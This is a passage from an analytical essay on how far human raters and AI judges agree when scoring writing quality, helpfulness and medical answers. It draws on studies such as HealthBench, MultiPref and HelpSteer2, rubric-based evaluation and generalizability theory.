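Training worked far better on a narrower task. In the "interlinear" test, candidates corrected a passage into which the examiners had put errors and awkward phrases. According to the ETS report *Reliability and Validity of an Interlinear Test of Writing Ability*, thoroughly trained readers followed detailed instructions to mark each correction as acceptable, partly acceptable or unacceptable. About 34 readers marked each of 24 candidates' papers from 1952, with a reliability of 0.95. But judging whether a sentence has been repaired leaves little room to disagree over whether ideas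 or flavour matter more, so training alone can't explain the rise from 0.41 to 0.95.

### Writers and general readers judge AI prose

Training in the craft of writing made a large difference in a recent experiment. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, and three AI models from 2024 did the same from identical instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

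Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt without labels and had to choose the better-written one. Each pair went to three of the MFA writers and to 19 or 21 college-educated general readers from a pool of 516. No writer judged their own work.

| Excerpts and readers | Chose the AI excerpt | Kappa | Implied agreement between two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, MFA writers | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
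| Prompted AI, general readers | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned AI, MFA writers | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned AI, general readers | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

The kappas (a version for more than two raters) and the shares for fine-tuned AI come from the paper. The shares for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios, and the last column is calculated from the other two columns.

The writers clearly preferred the human texts to those from prompted AI, while general readers preferred the AI texts by a narrower margin. A benchmark's result would therefore have depended on which group judged the texts.

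The general readers clearly preferred AI text overall but hardly agreed with each other by kappa, which measures agreement on individual pairs beyond what a shared preference would produce by chance. After the AI was fine-tuned, the writers chose its excerpt only 58% of the time, but they largely agreed on which pairs to choose it in.

One explanation, Hume's, is that practised critics notice more, and the experiment gives it some support. Commercial software identified 97% of the prompted AI excerpts as machine-written, and the more confident the software was, the less the writers liked the excerpt. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. Anyone can check a cliché count, which makes it this experiment's closest equivalent to the key on the leather strap in Hume's story. The software identified only 3% of the AI excerpts produced after fine-tuning, and the writers liked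 these, so they weren't simply loyal to human prose.

But the general readers weren't put off by text that the software could detect, and counting clichés doesn't show that they were wrong to enjoy it. The writers had also trained at a small set of elite programmes, where they may have learned the same tastes. They earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so some of the difference may be because the writers took more care. Carelessness can't explain all of it, because it would pull the choices towards 50%, and the general readers preferred the AI text too consistently across thousands of votes for this to be chance.

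Individual lay readers can often disagree about stories even when the crowd's preference is fairly predictable. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users answer the same writing prompt, with upvotes as the label. The best off-the-shelf judge picked the more popular story 73% of the time, and models the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

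Those percentages are for pairs that had passed several filters. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals were close. They also kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't simply had longer to collect votes. These filters were sensible, but they removed many of the pairs on which readers were most likely to split. Readers also upvote some qualities more than others. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke.

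They then had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that their trained judge ranked best and worst for each prompt. Each pair received 10 to 13 votes, with 57% of all votes going to the top-ranked story and 41% to the bottom-ranked one. The judge's rankings partly reflected popular taste but predicted individual readers' choices poorly. Fein and colleagues don't report how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

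### Splitting good writing into parts

Editors routinely point out passages that don't work, so they might agree more about the parts of a text than about the whole. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this with three professional copy-editors in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025). "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from a machine. All three editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries. For each text, they first said whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the bad passages and gave a reason for each, such as repetition or irrelevance.

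On the overall question, kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, which is close to chance. A statistic that is less sensitive to how common each label is gave slightly better results, from 0.07 to 0.21. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted in the articles overlapped with another editor's highlights. That overlap isn't corrected for chance, and editors who highlight a lot will overlap a lot. Even so, the editors seem to have noticed many of the same problems and disagreed about whether those problems made an article slop.

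The editors also disagreed about how to categorise the problems, even after three rounds of discussion to align their judgements. Measured by kappa, their agreement was no higher than 0.18 for any category. By the other statistic, it was good for factual errors (0.75) but poor for tone (0.24). Dividing a judgement into categories helps only if the categories are clearer than the overall judgement, and "tone" may not be.

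*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese-language benchmark of 1,302 writing tasks in 12 genres. AI judges score each text on separate traits of content, such as logic and richness, and of format, such as paragraphing. The benchmark combines these scores using explicit weights, which another model sets for each task before any text is scored, so logic can count for more in an argument than in a poem. Alongside content and format, the third component is the overall impression, which the researchers don't divide into traits.

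To check the results, 36 annotators with writing backgrounds rated nine models' texts for 221 of the tasks. Two of them scored each text from 1 to 5 after training on written guidelines. They agreed far more than the ETS readers had, with a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. The guidelines probably explain some of this agreement. But the researchers also had the five experts who had agreed most with their colleagues re-check every annotation. If the agreement figures were calculated after that check, it explains some of the agreement too.

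Feng and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.93 between their method and human judgement, calculated from the average scores of whole models. Averaging over hundreds of texts cancels most of the disagreement about individual ones, so a method could do this well and still often misjudge which of two essays people prefer. The tree itself may not contribute much. On open-ended tasks, the correlation was 0.90 for the overall impression alone and 0.89 for the full tree. On tasks with an outline to follow, the figures were 0.81 and 0.85. These gaps are small given how few models were compared.

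Another option is to count things and dispense with raters. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, ran each task up to ten times, and measured four habits: overshooting the requested length, starting the same way every time, writing paragraphs of uniform length, and using stock constructions. The total is

0.35 × length + 0.30 × openers + 0.20 × rhythm + 0.15 × stock constructions

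Anyone who runs the code on the published texts will get the same numbers, but the ranking depends on weights that Roongta and colleagues chose themselves. When they tried 500 random sets of weights, none preserved the full order of the 18 models. Mistral Large scored worst in 97% of the trials, while Kimi K2.6, which scored best under the published weights, ranked first in only 58%.

The order of the models can change with the weight given to each habit. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 24.8 for repeated openers and 19.2 for excess length, while Kimi scores 32.2 and 8.0 (lower is better). If only those two habits counted, DeepSeek would come out ahead once openers carried more than about 60% of the weight. This is the same problem as with essays A and B, although here there are no raters and the measurements are not in dispute.

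The researchers also asked visitors to a website which of two texts was sloppier. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the formula's (−0.12), but there were so few votes that the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative.

### Do people agree about helpfulness?

Early studies of general assistance found respectable agreement. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A year later, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had experts, mostly graduate students, vote on the answers. Any two of these experts agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when the same analysis included them. If each option were equally popular, chance agreement would be 50% and 33%, giving kappas of roughly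 0.62 and 0.45.

Those figures revealed little about why people disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose public versions had included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by four people drawn from both crowdworkers and experts. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each answer separately for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues also restored the samples with the most disagreement, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

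Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it *significantly* better. Agreement beyond chance, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

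The researchers then examined samples of the diverging pairs and noted what seemed to have caused each disagreement. Many disagreements had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative requests | 14% | 22% |
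| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model replied in 356 words and the other in 53. It's hard to call a preference for either reply a mistake. Other requests are unclear, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other started to act like one.

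Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. The table supports this, with some reservations. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples, and when raters split over two answers of different lengths, length may not be the reason. Three of the researchers labelled some of the same pairs independently, and their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often assigned different causes to the same pair. Errors in the answers also contributed to about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 splits, and some raters may have missed them.

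Experts still disagree when they judge work in their own field and take their time. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses realistic assignments from many occupations, and experts in each occupation compare the resulting work without knowing who or what produced it. On a set of 220 tasks, the experts spent more than an hour on the average comparison and wrote detailed justifications. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an experimental AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The experts agreed much more often than the 50% expected by chance, but haste is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. Physicians who assess medical answers also disagree often, even when they use a checklist.

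### Nine raters and a correlation of 0.967

Unlike the other studies, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found almost perfect agreement among nine people who scored 300 AI answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. If people can agree this well, perhaps raters in the other studies agreed less only because they were the wrong people for the task or had bad instructions.

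The answers suggest a different explanation. They came from a small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Half of them were no longer than 77 characters, about one line of text, and the shortest had only three. The 100 questions included 20 each on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. A model this weak fails many such questions outright, and a one-line answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

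A wide range of quality pushes correlations up even if the raters are no more precise. Suppose each rater's score is the answer's quality plus a personal deviation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If quality has a standard deviation of 27 points across the answers, the expected correlation is

27² / (27² + 5²) = 0.967

If the same raters judged in the same way, but the answers varied in quality by only 3.35 points, their correlation would be 0.31, as it was in 1961. Tiwari doesn't report how widely the scores were spread, so this explanation is possible but not demonstrated. HoWToBench reports a similar result from asking experts to pick the best of four texts, one by a human and three by AI models. The human text won about nine times in ten, and two experts made the same choice 96.7% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still about 0.83.

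The range of quality can't fully explain how much readers agree, because the 1961 papers also came from students of widely varying ability. But a freshman essay can be strong in ideas and weak in mechanics, while one line of GPT-2 output gives a reader far fewer qualities to weigh against each other. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and warns that these interact. An essay's mixed strengths are a problem in the data, but they divide readers only if the task lets readers decide how to weigh them and the readers weigh them differently. Diederich and colleagues left that decision entirely to their readers. The interlinear test removed it, and its readers reached 0.95.

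Tiwari's paper doesn't describe the raters' background or make clear whether they used the AI judges' scoring guide, which describes each band of 20 points. If they did, or if they all came from the same course, their scores would probably correlate more highly. The paper also doesn't report the raters' agreement separately for the 60 writing answers, which would be the most useful figure for a benchmark of writing. The correlation across all 300 answers could be very high because the raters all recognised which sums were wrong.

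Current models seldom fail as obviously as GPT-2 did, so raters comparing two of them in a benchmark usually see two competent answers. We can't infer from the 0.967 figure how often raters will agree about such answers, and GDPval's 71% is probably closer to the actual rate.

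## Does a detailed checklist give quality a correct answer?

Two people who disagree about whether the firm boiler letter is helpful may still agree that it gives the date of the breakdown and asks for a repair within a week. This is the argument for using rubric criteria. The organisers write a checklist of ten or twenty narrow yes-or-no questions to replace a single overall verdict. A rater answers each question, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

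If every item on a checklist has a correct answer, so does the score calculated from those answers. But somebody still has to show that the items do have correct answers, and that this score measures helpfulness better than one based on different items or a different formula.

### How HealthBench marks an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the idea to 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by a language model to physicians' specifications. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria an answer meets.

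Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. The score is

total points for the criteria met / total of all the positive points

and anything below zero counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician's haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure.

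| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user in the first sentence or two to call for emergency help | +10 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 |

The assistant they tested, their own company's product, mentioned fluids but not the emergency call or a dose. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, so its score was zero.

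Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, recur across many. OpenAI had physicians mark answers against these 34 and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

The justification for the other criteria is less clear. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. *Position* (2026) reports an audit of a separate benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in which published guidelines supported about 89% of the clinical criteria and contradicted 28 of the 985. But a guideline that recommends fluids doesn't establish that a good answer must mention them, or that mentioning them should earn seven points.

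### Where the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the physicians' marks, which came from 186 people. The marks covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation, and 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases, even though these were the best-vetted criteria in the benchmark.

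A few unusually strict or lenient physicians didn't cause this disagreement. Which physician gave the mark accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 of a percentage point. Rewriting a handful of bad criteria wouldn't remove most of the disagreement either. Which criterion they were marking accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the marks, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others, but only about 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians split.

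Physicians agreed most about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split more often on borderline ones. Some of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality from the same marks they used to measure disagreement. When two physicians split, the pass rate for that case is 50% by definition. The pattern remained when they excluded each case from its own quality estimate, but it then explained only about 3% of the variation.

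The most useful clue comes from tags that physicians had assigned to some of the conversations in a separate exercise.

| What the physicians found in the request | Cases with a split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians don't disagree more when the medicine itself is uncertain, perhaps because a criterion can be judged without knowing the diagnosis. Two physicians can agree that an answer admits uncertainty, for example, even if neither knows what is wrong with the patient. Missing context can cause disagreement, as in the boiler example, because physicians who imagine different patients may reach different verdicts on the same advice.

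Borgohain and Mariathas therefore suggest filling in the missing facts. This is sensible, but they compared existing requests and didn't test what happens when someone completes a vague one. The criteria may also have differed between the groups, since vague requests lend themselves to criteria about asking for more information. Physicians split on such criteria in 30% of cases, more than on any other theme. The three tags also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

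### What is in the other 81.8%?

Differences between physicians and between criteria leave 81.8% of the variance in the marks unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this residual as case-specific disagreement plus random inconsistency, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

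If physicians always agreed and exactly half of the answers met each criterion, neither the physician's identity nor the criterion would help predict a mark. The residual would therefore be 100% despite complete agreement.

The published totals are enough for a rough estimate of agreement beyond chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who marked at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which gives

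1 − 22.5 / 35.4 ≈ 0.36

This treats every case as if it had two physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that 22.0% of physician pairs disagreed, which would give 0.38.

By the same rough estimate, both physicians share about 36% of the variance in the marks. The criterion explains 16 points of that, and the other 20 or so reflect differences between answers that both physicians recognised. So around a quarter of the "residual" is agreement about which answers were better, and the rest, roughly 60 points, is disagreement.

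No physician marked the same case twice, so we don't know how much of that disagreement is carelessness, but it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists shown a borderline slide a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

An agreement of 0.36 falls between the figures for overall preferences in MultiPref (0.27) and HelpSteer2 (0.39). The tasks and raters were too different for a fair comparison, but raters clearly still disagreed when the questions were yes-or-no. A total over 11 criteria should be steadier than any single mark, just as two readings of an essay are steadier than one, but the individual marks can still be contestable.

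### Do AI judges do better with a checklist?

Checklists can make AI judges much more consistent with each other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, replacing scores on broad dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between AI judges from 0.35 to 0.82. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap models could mark exams as well as expensive ones if they had a rubric, and that without one the judges gave higher scores and agreed less. But nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric. An exam has an official answer because somebody has already decided what is correct, whereas there is no official answer for a task like writing a letter about a boiler.

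AI judges can also become more consistent with one another without agreeing more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI editor rewrite the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges' agreement beyond chance rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, the judges' agreement with one another started at 0.375, close to the physicians' level, and the rewriting had no detectable effect on it. Han and Kim point out that disagreement between judges can reveal an ambiguous clause, but not which reading the human raters had in mind.

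*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of holistic and itemised judging. AI judges decided whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or didn't support a candidate answer. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. In the holistic version, the judge considered correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together. In one itemised version, it split the candidate answer into separate claims and checked each against the reference.

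On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions whose full answers have several parts, the holistic judges were right 70% to 85% of the time and the itemised judges 55% to 78%. All four models did better with the holistic rubric. They also did better with it on QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers, but by smaller margins. This is probably because half of a correct answer still contains only true claims, so a judge that checks them one at a time finds no errors and doesn't notice what is missing.

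Itemising worked very well when judges split the *reference*, rather than the candidate, into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one. On ASQA, these judges were right 87% to 98% of the time, well above the holistic judges. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric. Itemising therefore helps if the items cover the ways an answer can fail.

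Zhang could call these verdicts right or wrong because the labels were true by construction. The complete answers were copies of the reference, and the incomplete ones in ASQA and QAMPARI contained half of the reference's answers. But the result depended on the standard. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and was more forgiving about omissions, splitting the candidate beat the holistic rubric by one or two answers for each judge.

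Most quality judgements have no reference answer to split into checklist items. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for itemised rubrics on such judgements. On instruction-following tasks, the Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's overall scores and the experts' was 0.54. For checklist marks, it was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered each question separately, and 0.17 when it answered them all at once and said yes too often.

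GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better, but the human results in the same study are harder to attribute to the technology. The same experts gave each response an overall score and a set of yes-or-no marks. The rankings by overall score and by share of "yes" marks had a tau of only 0.53. One possible reason is that the checklist counted every instruction equally, while the experts gave some instructions more weight in their overall scores.

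*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) compared the two approaches with 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers either marked them against expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two. Their choices favoured the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores and 50% for guessing. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for marking.

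When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements for each task, the correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubrics. Pooling makes the gap look larger, because a modest but consistent preference is enough to order three levels correctly. The intended order is also a questionable ground truth, because it reflects what the model was told to produce, and better levels tended to be longer. In a follow-up that reversed which document was longer, length appeared to account for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better level. The rubrics may also have left out the qualities the researchers varied, such as nuance and analytical depth. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

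### Choosing the lines, the points and the threshold

With a checklist, some disagreements about which answer is better become disagreements about what the checklist should include. In the haemophilia case, suppose one answer says only "call for emergency help", and another recommends fluids and the right dose of clotting factor but never mentions calling anyone. The emergency answer scores 10 / 25 = 0.40, and the treatment answer scores (7 + 8 − 10) / 25 = 0.20. If the organisers delete the negative criterion because it largely repeats the first one, the treatment answer rises to 0.60 and ranks first. Even if all the raters agreed on which criteria each answer met, the ranking would still depend on whether the negative criterion belonged in the checklist.

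Checklists that look interchangeable can also give different results. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which the same AI model wrote three checklists for each coding task. The checklists were almost identical in average length and in how they divided weight between topics. But scores for the same piece of code varied about four times as much between checklists as between repeated markings with one checklist.

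The effect can be far larger when an answer has to meet every line. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had AI judges mark security reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which reports were correct. The judges passed 96% of the correct reports when they used a checklist of six hand-written lines, but only 4% when they used one of twelve AI-written lines. They rejected every flawed report with either checklist, and changing the judge made little difference. The AI-written checklist included requirements that weren't in the task, such as giving advice on how to fix a problem.

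Under such a rule, small faults in the lines compound. If ten lines each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) will pass. With another AI-written checklist, Asgari and colleagues raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6% to 69% just by allowing one "no". They also found a good reason to use a checklist, as the default judge, which had none, passed every report that left out a finding because it had no instruction to check for completeness.

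The points on each line of a checklist are weights, so the total still depends on priorities, although the choice of weights doesn't always matter much. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of web search, giving all criteria equal weight reduced an AI judge's agreement with people only from 79.3% to 79.0%. Removing the negative criteria reduced it to 72.8%. Weights matter most when answers have different strengths, as the emergency and treatment answers do.

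Someone also has to decide how fully a response must satisfy a criterion to count as meeting it. A letter that asks for a repair "as soon as possible" only partly meets a criterion about setting a deadline. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that dropping a middle grade for partly met criteria raised agreement between AI judges and people by about 20 percentage points, and takes this as evidence that partial credit adds ambiguity. Much of the gain could come from having fewer options, since random guessing would also score about 17 points higher with two equally common grades than with three. Raters still have to grade borderline letters, but now only as a pass or a fail.

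Organisers can instead keep only the criteria with a clear boundary. For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians did this with the checklists for 200 HealthBench conversations. They discarded subjective criteria of style, such as conciseness, and eight conversations had no criteria left. The remaining criteria are easier to mark correctly, but they no longer cover length, the most common apparent cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

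## Can disagreement show whether a correct answer exists?

Disagreement doesn't show that a question has no correct answer. If fifty people have two seconds to decide whether 221 × 37 is more than 8,200, they will probably split, although the product is 8,177. Nor does high agreement show that the popular answer is correct, since most of the fifty could wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

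Two studies from 2026, both about research ideas, show what can go wrong with two inferences that benchmark builders are still tempted to make: that a low kappa proves a quality is subjective, and that a high kappa justifies treating the majority vote as the gold label.

### Editors and research pitches

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned 120 published management articles into short pitches that gave only the research question and the theory. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort pitches into four tiers, from exceptional to limited, and compared their ratings with the tier of the journal that published each article.

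The editors' kappa was 0.047, barely above chance. But Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can give partial credit for near misses, was 0.307. The editors roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, much as Mr Easy and Ms Measly did.

The expert editors hardly agreed on the tiers, even though each pitch had a correct one. Individual editors named the right tier 36.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches for which the vote had a clear winner. AI models trained on about 4,500 other pitches and their tiers scored between 55.0% and 59.2% on the full set, so the pitches contained information about the tier that the editors mostly missed.

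However, the question was which tier of journal had published the paper, and it's doubtful that the answer measures the quality of the idea. Management experts on the research team used their own judgement to sort the 19 journals into tiers. The journals had accepted whole papers, including methods and results that the pitches left out, so a dull idea with superb data could count as exceptional. A model can also do well by learning which topics leading journals tend to publish. One model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 chose "exceptional" about 50% too often for recent pitches, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. They call the tier a proxy for quality, not ground truth. So 41.6% is a poor score at predicting the tier, but it doesn't show that the editors misjudged the ideas.

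### AI judges that agree with one another

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested whether later research had taken up 90 computer-generated questions about astronomy. Raters read each question with abstracts of later papers and labeled it "answered", "partially addressed", "posed but still open", or "not addressed".

In Mao's study, two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. Two recent AI judges from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60, but the study's five AI judges agreed with the professionals at only 0.17 to 0.26. Mao concludes that validating an AI judge against another AI judge would have overstated its reliability about threefold.

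The exact multiple is uncertain, because there were only two human raters and the non-expert agreed with none of the other raters. The study also shows that models can agree without judging well. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, had the highest kappa, 0.71, largely because both almost never used the label "answered". Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four labels, so their agreement needs another explanation, perhaps similar training data or a similar idea of what counts as an answer.

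AI judges can also agree more than people because they apply a shared standard more consistently. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, two AI judges gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, while people agreed with one another 44.0% of the time and with the AI judges about 64% of the time. These results would be expected if people and AI judges had roughly the same standard but people applied it less consistently. High agreement among AI judges is weak evidence because it could come from consistent use of a shared standard or from a shared bias.

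### Asking the same person twice

If raters disagree because they have different standards, each should give much the same answer when they rate the same item again. If they are guessing or careless, they should often change their answers.

When two people disagree about which of two AI answers is better, part of the reason may be that neither has a settled view. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, although a gap that size could be due to chance in so small a sample.

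*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its raters judged how similar two AI responses were, and their ratings were very stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order after a long delay. But agreement between raters was low, with an alpha of only 0.37 for overall similarity. The raters seem to have had consistent but different ideas of what makes two texts similar.

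One person can even be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into labeled segments, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, turns this comparison into a calculation. If several raters judge the same texts more than once, the variance of their ratings has, in a simple version, four parts:

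σ²(rating) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(item × rater) + σ²(occasion)

The item part of the variation in ratings comes from differences that raters agree exist between the texts. The rater part comes from some raters being more generous or strict than others. The item × rater interaction is large when particular raters favour particular texts, for example because some readers care most about ideas. The occasion part is the change when the same rater judges the same text again, plus any leftover error.

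If n raters each judge every text k times, the reliability of the average scores for ranking the texts is

G = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(item × rater) / n + σ²(occasion) / (n × k)]

Generosity drops out, as it does from a correlation. Here are two invented panels, with generosity left out:

| | Unsteady panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Item × rater variance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
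| Occasion variance | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between one rater's first and second ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If each rater judges only once, the unsteady panel can't be distinguished from the divided one. With five raters, both have a G of 0.77. A second round of judging raises G to 0.85 for the unsteady panel but only to 0.78 for the divided one, whose members would mostly give the same judgments again.

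Many datasets have no second round of ratings. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through simulated scores for 120 short requests by learners of English, each marked once by each of three human raters. The item variance is 0.871, the rater variance is 0.145, and the remaining 0.391 combines the interaction between raters and items with variation between occasions. One rater's scores have a reliability of 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69, and the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.87. These figures can't show whether the raters had different standards or were inconsistent.

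The same simulation shows how a shared bias can be mistaken for quality. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the scores of three simulated AI judges, each using four versions of the instructions. Every combination of judge and instructions was highly consistent from run to run, with alphas of 0.91 to 0.94. The AI judges' average correlated at 0.88 with the human average and agreed with the human raters at least as well as those raters agreed with one another. None of these checks exposed the bias, because a preference that all the AI judges share counts as item variance. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of the answers. An extra 9.5 words or so added 0.23 points on a six-point scale.

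Repeated runs also provide little information about what a different judge would decide. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that, in the real AI-judge systems it analysed, the choice of judge was most often the main source of variance, and further runs mattered much less.

### Adding context, and talking it over

Another test is to supply missing context, which Borgohain and Mariathas suggested for vague medical requests but didn't try. Chen and Zhang tried it on other tasks in *Judgment Sieve* (2023). Crowdworkers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 online comments. Each worker marked the range of ratings they found acceptable instead of a single point on the scale. The researchers called it ambiguity when a worker was unsure and so marked a wide range, and disagreement when workers' ranges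 overlapped less than chance would predict.

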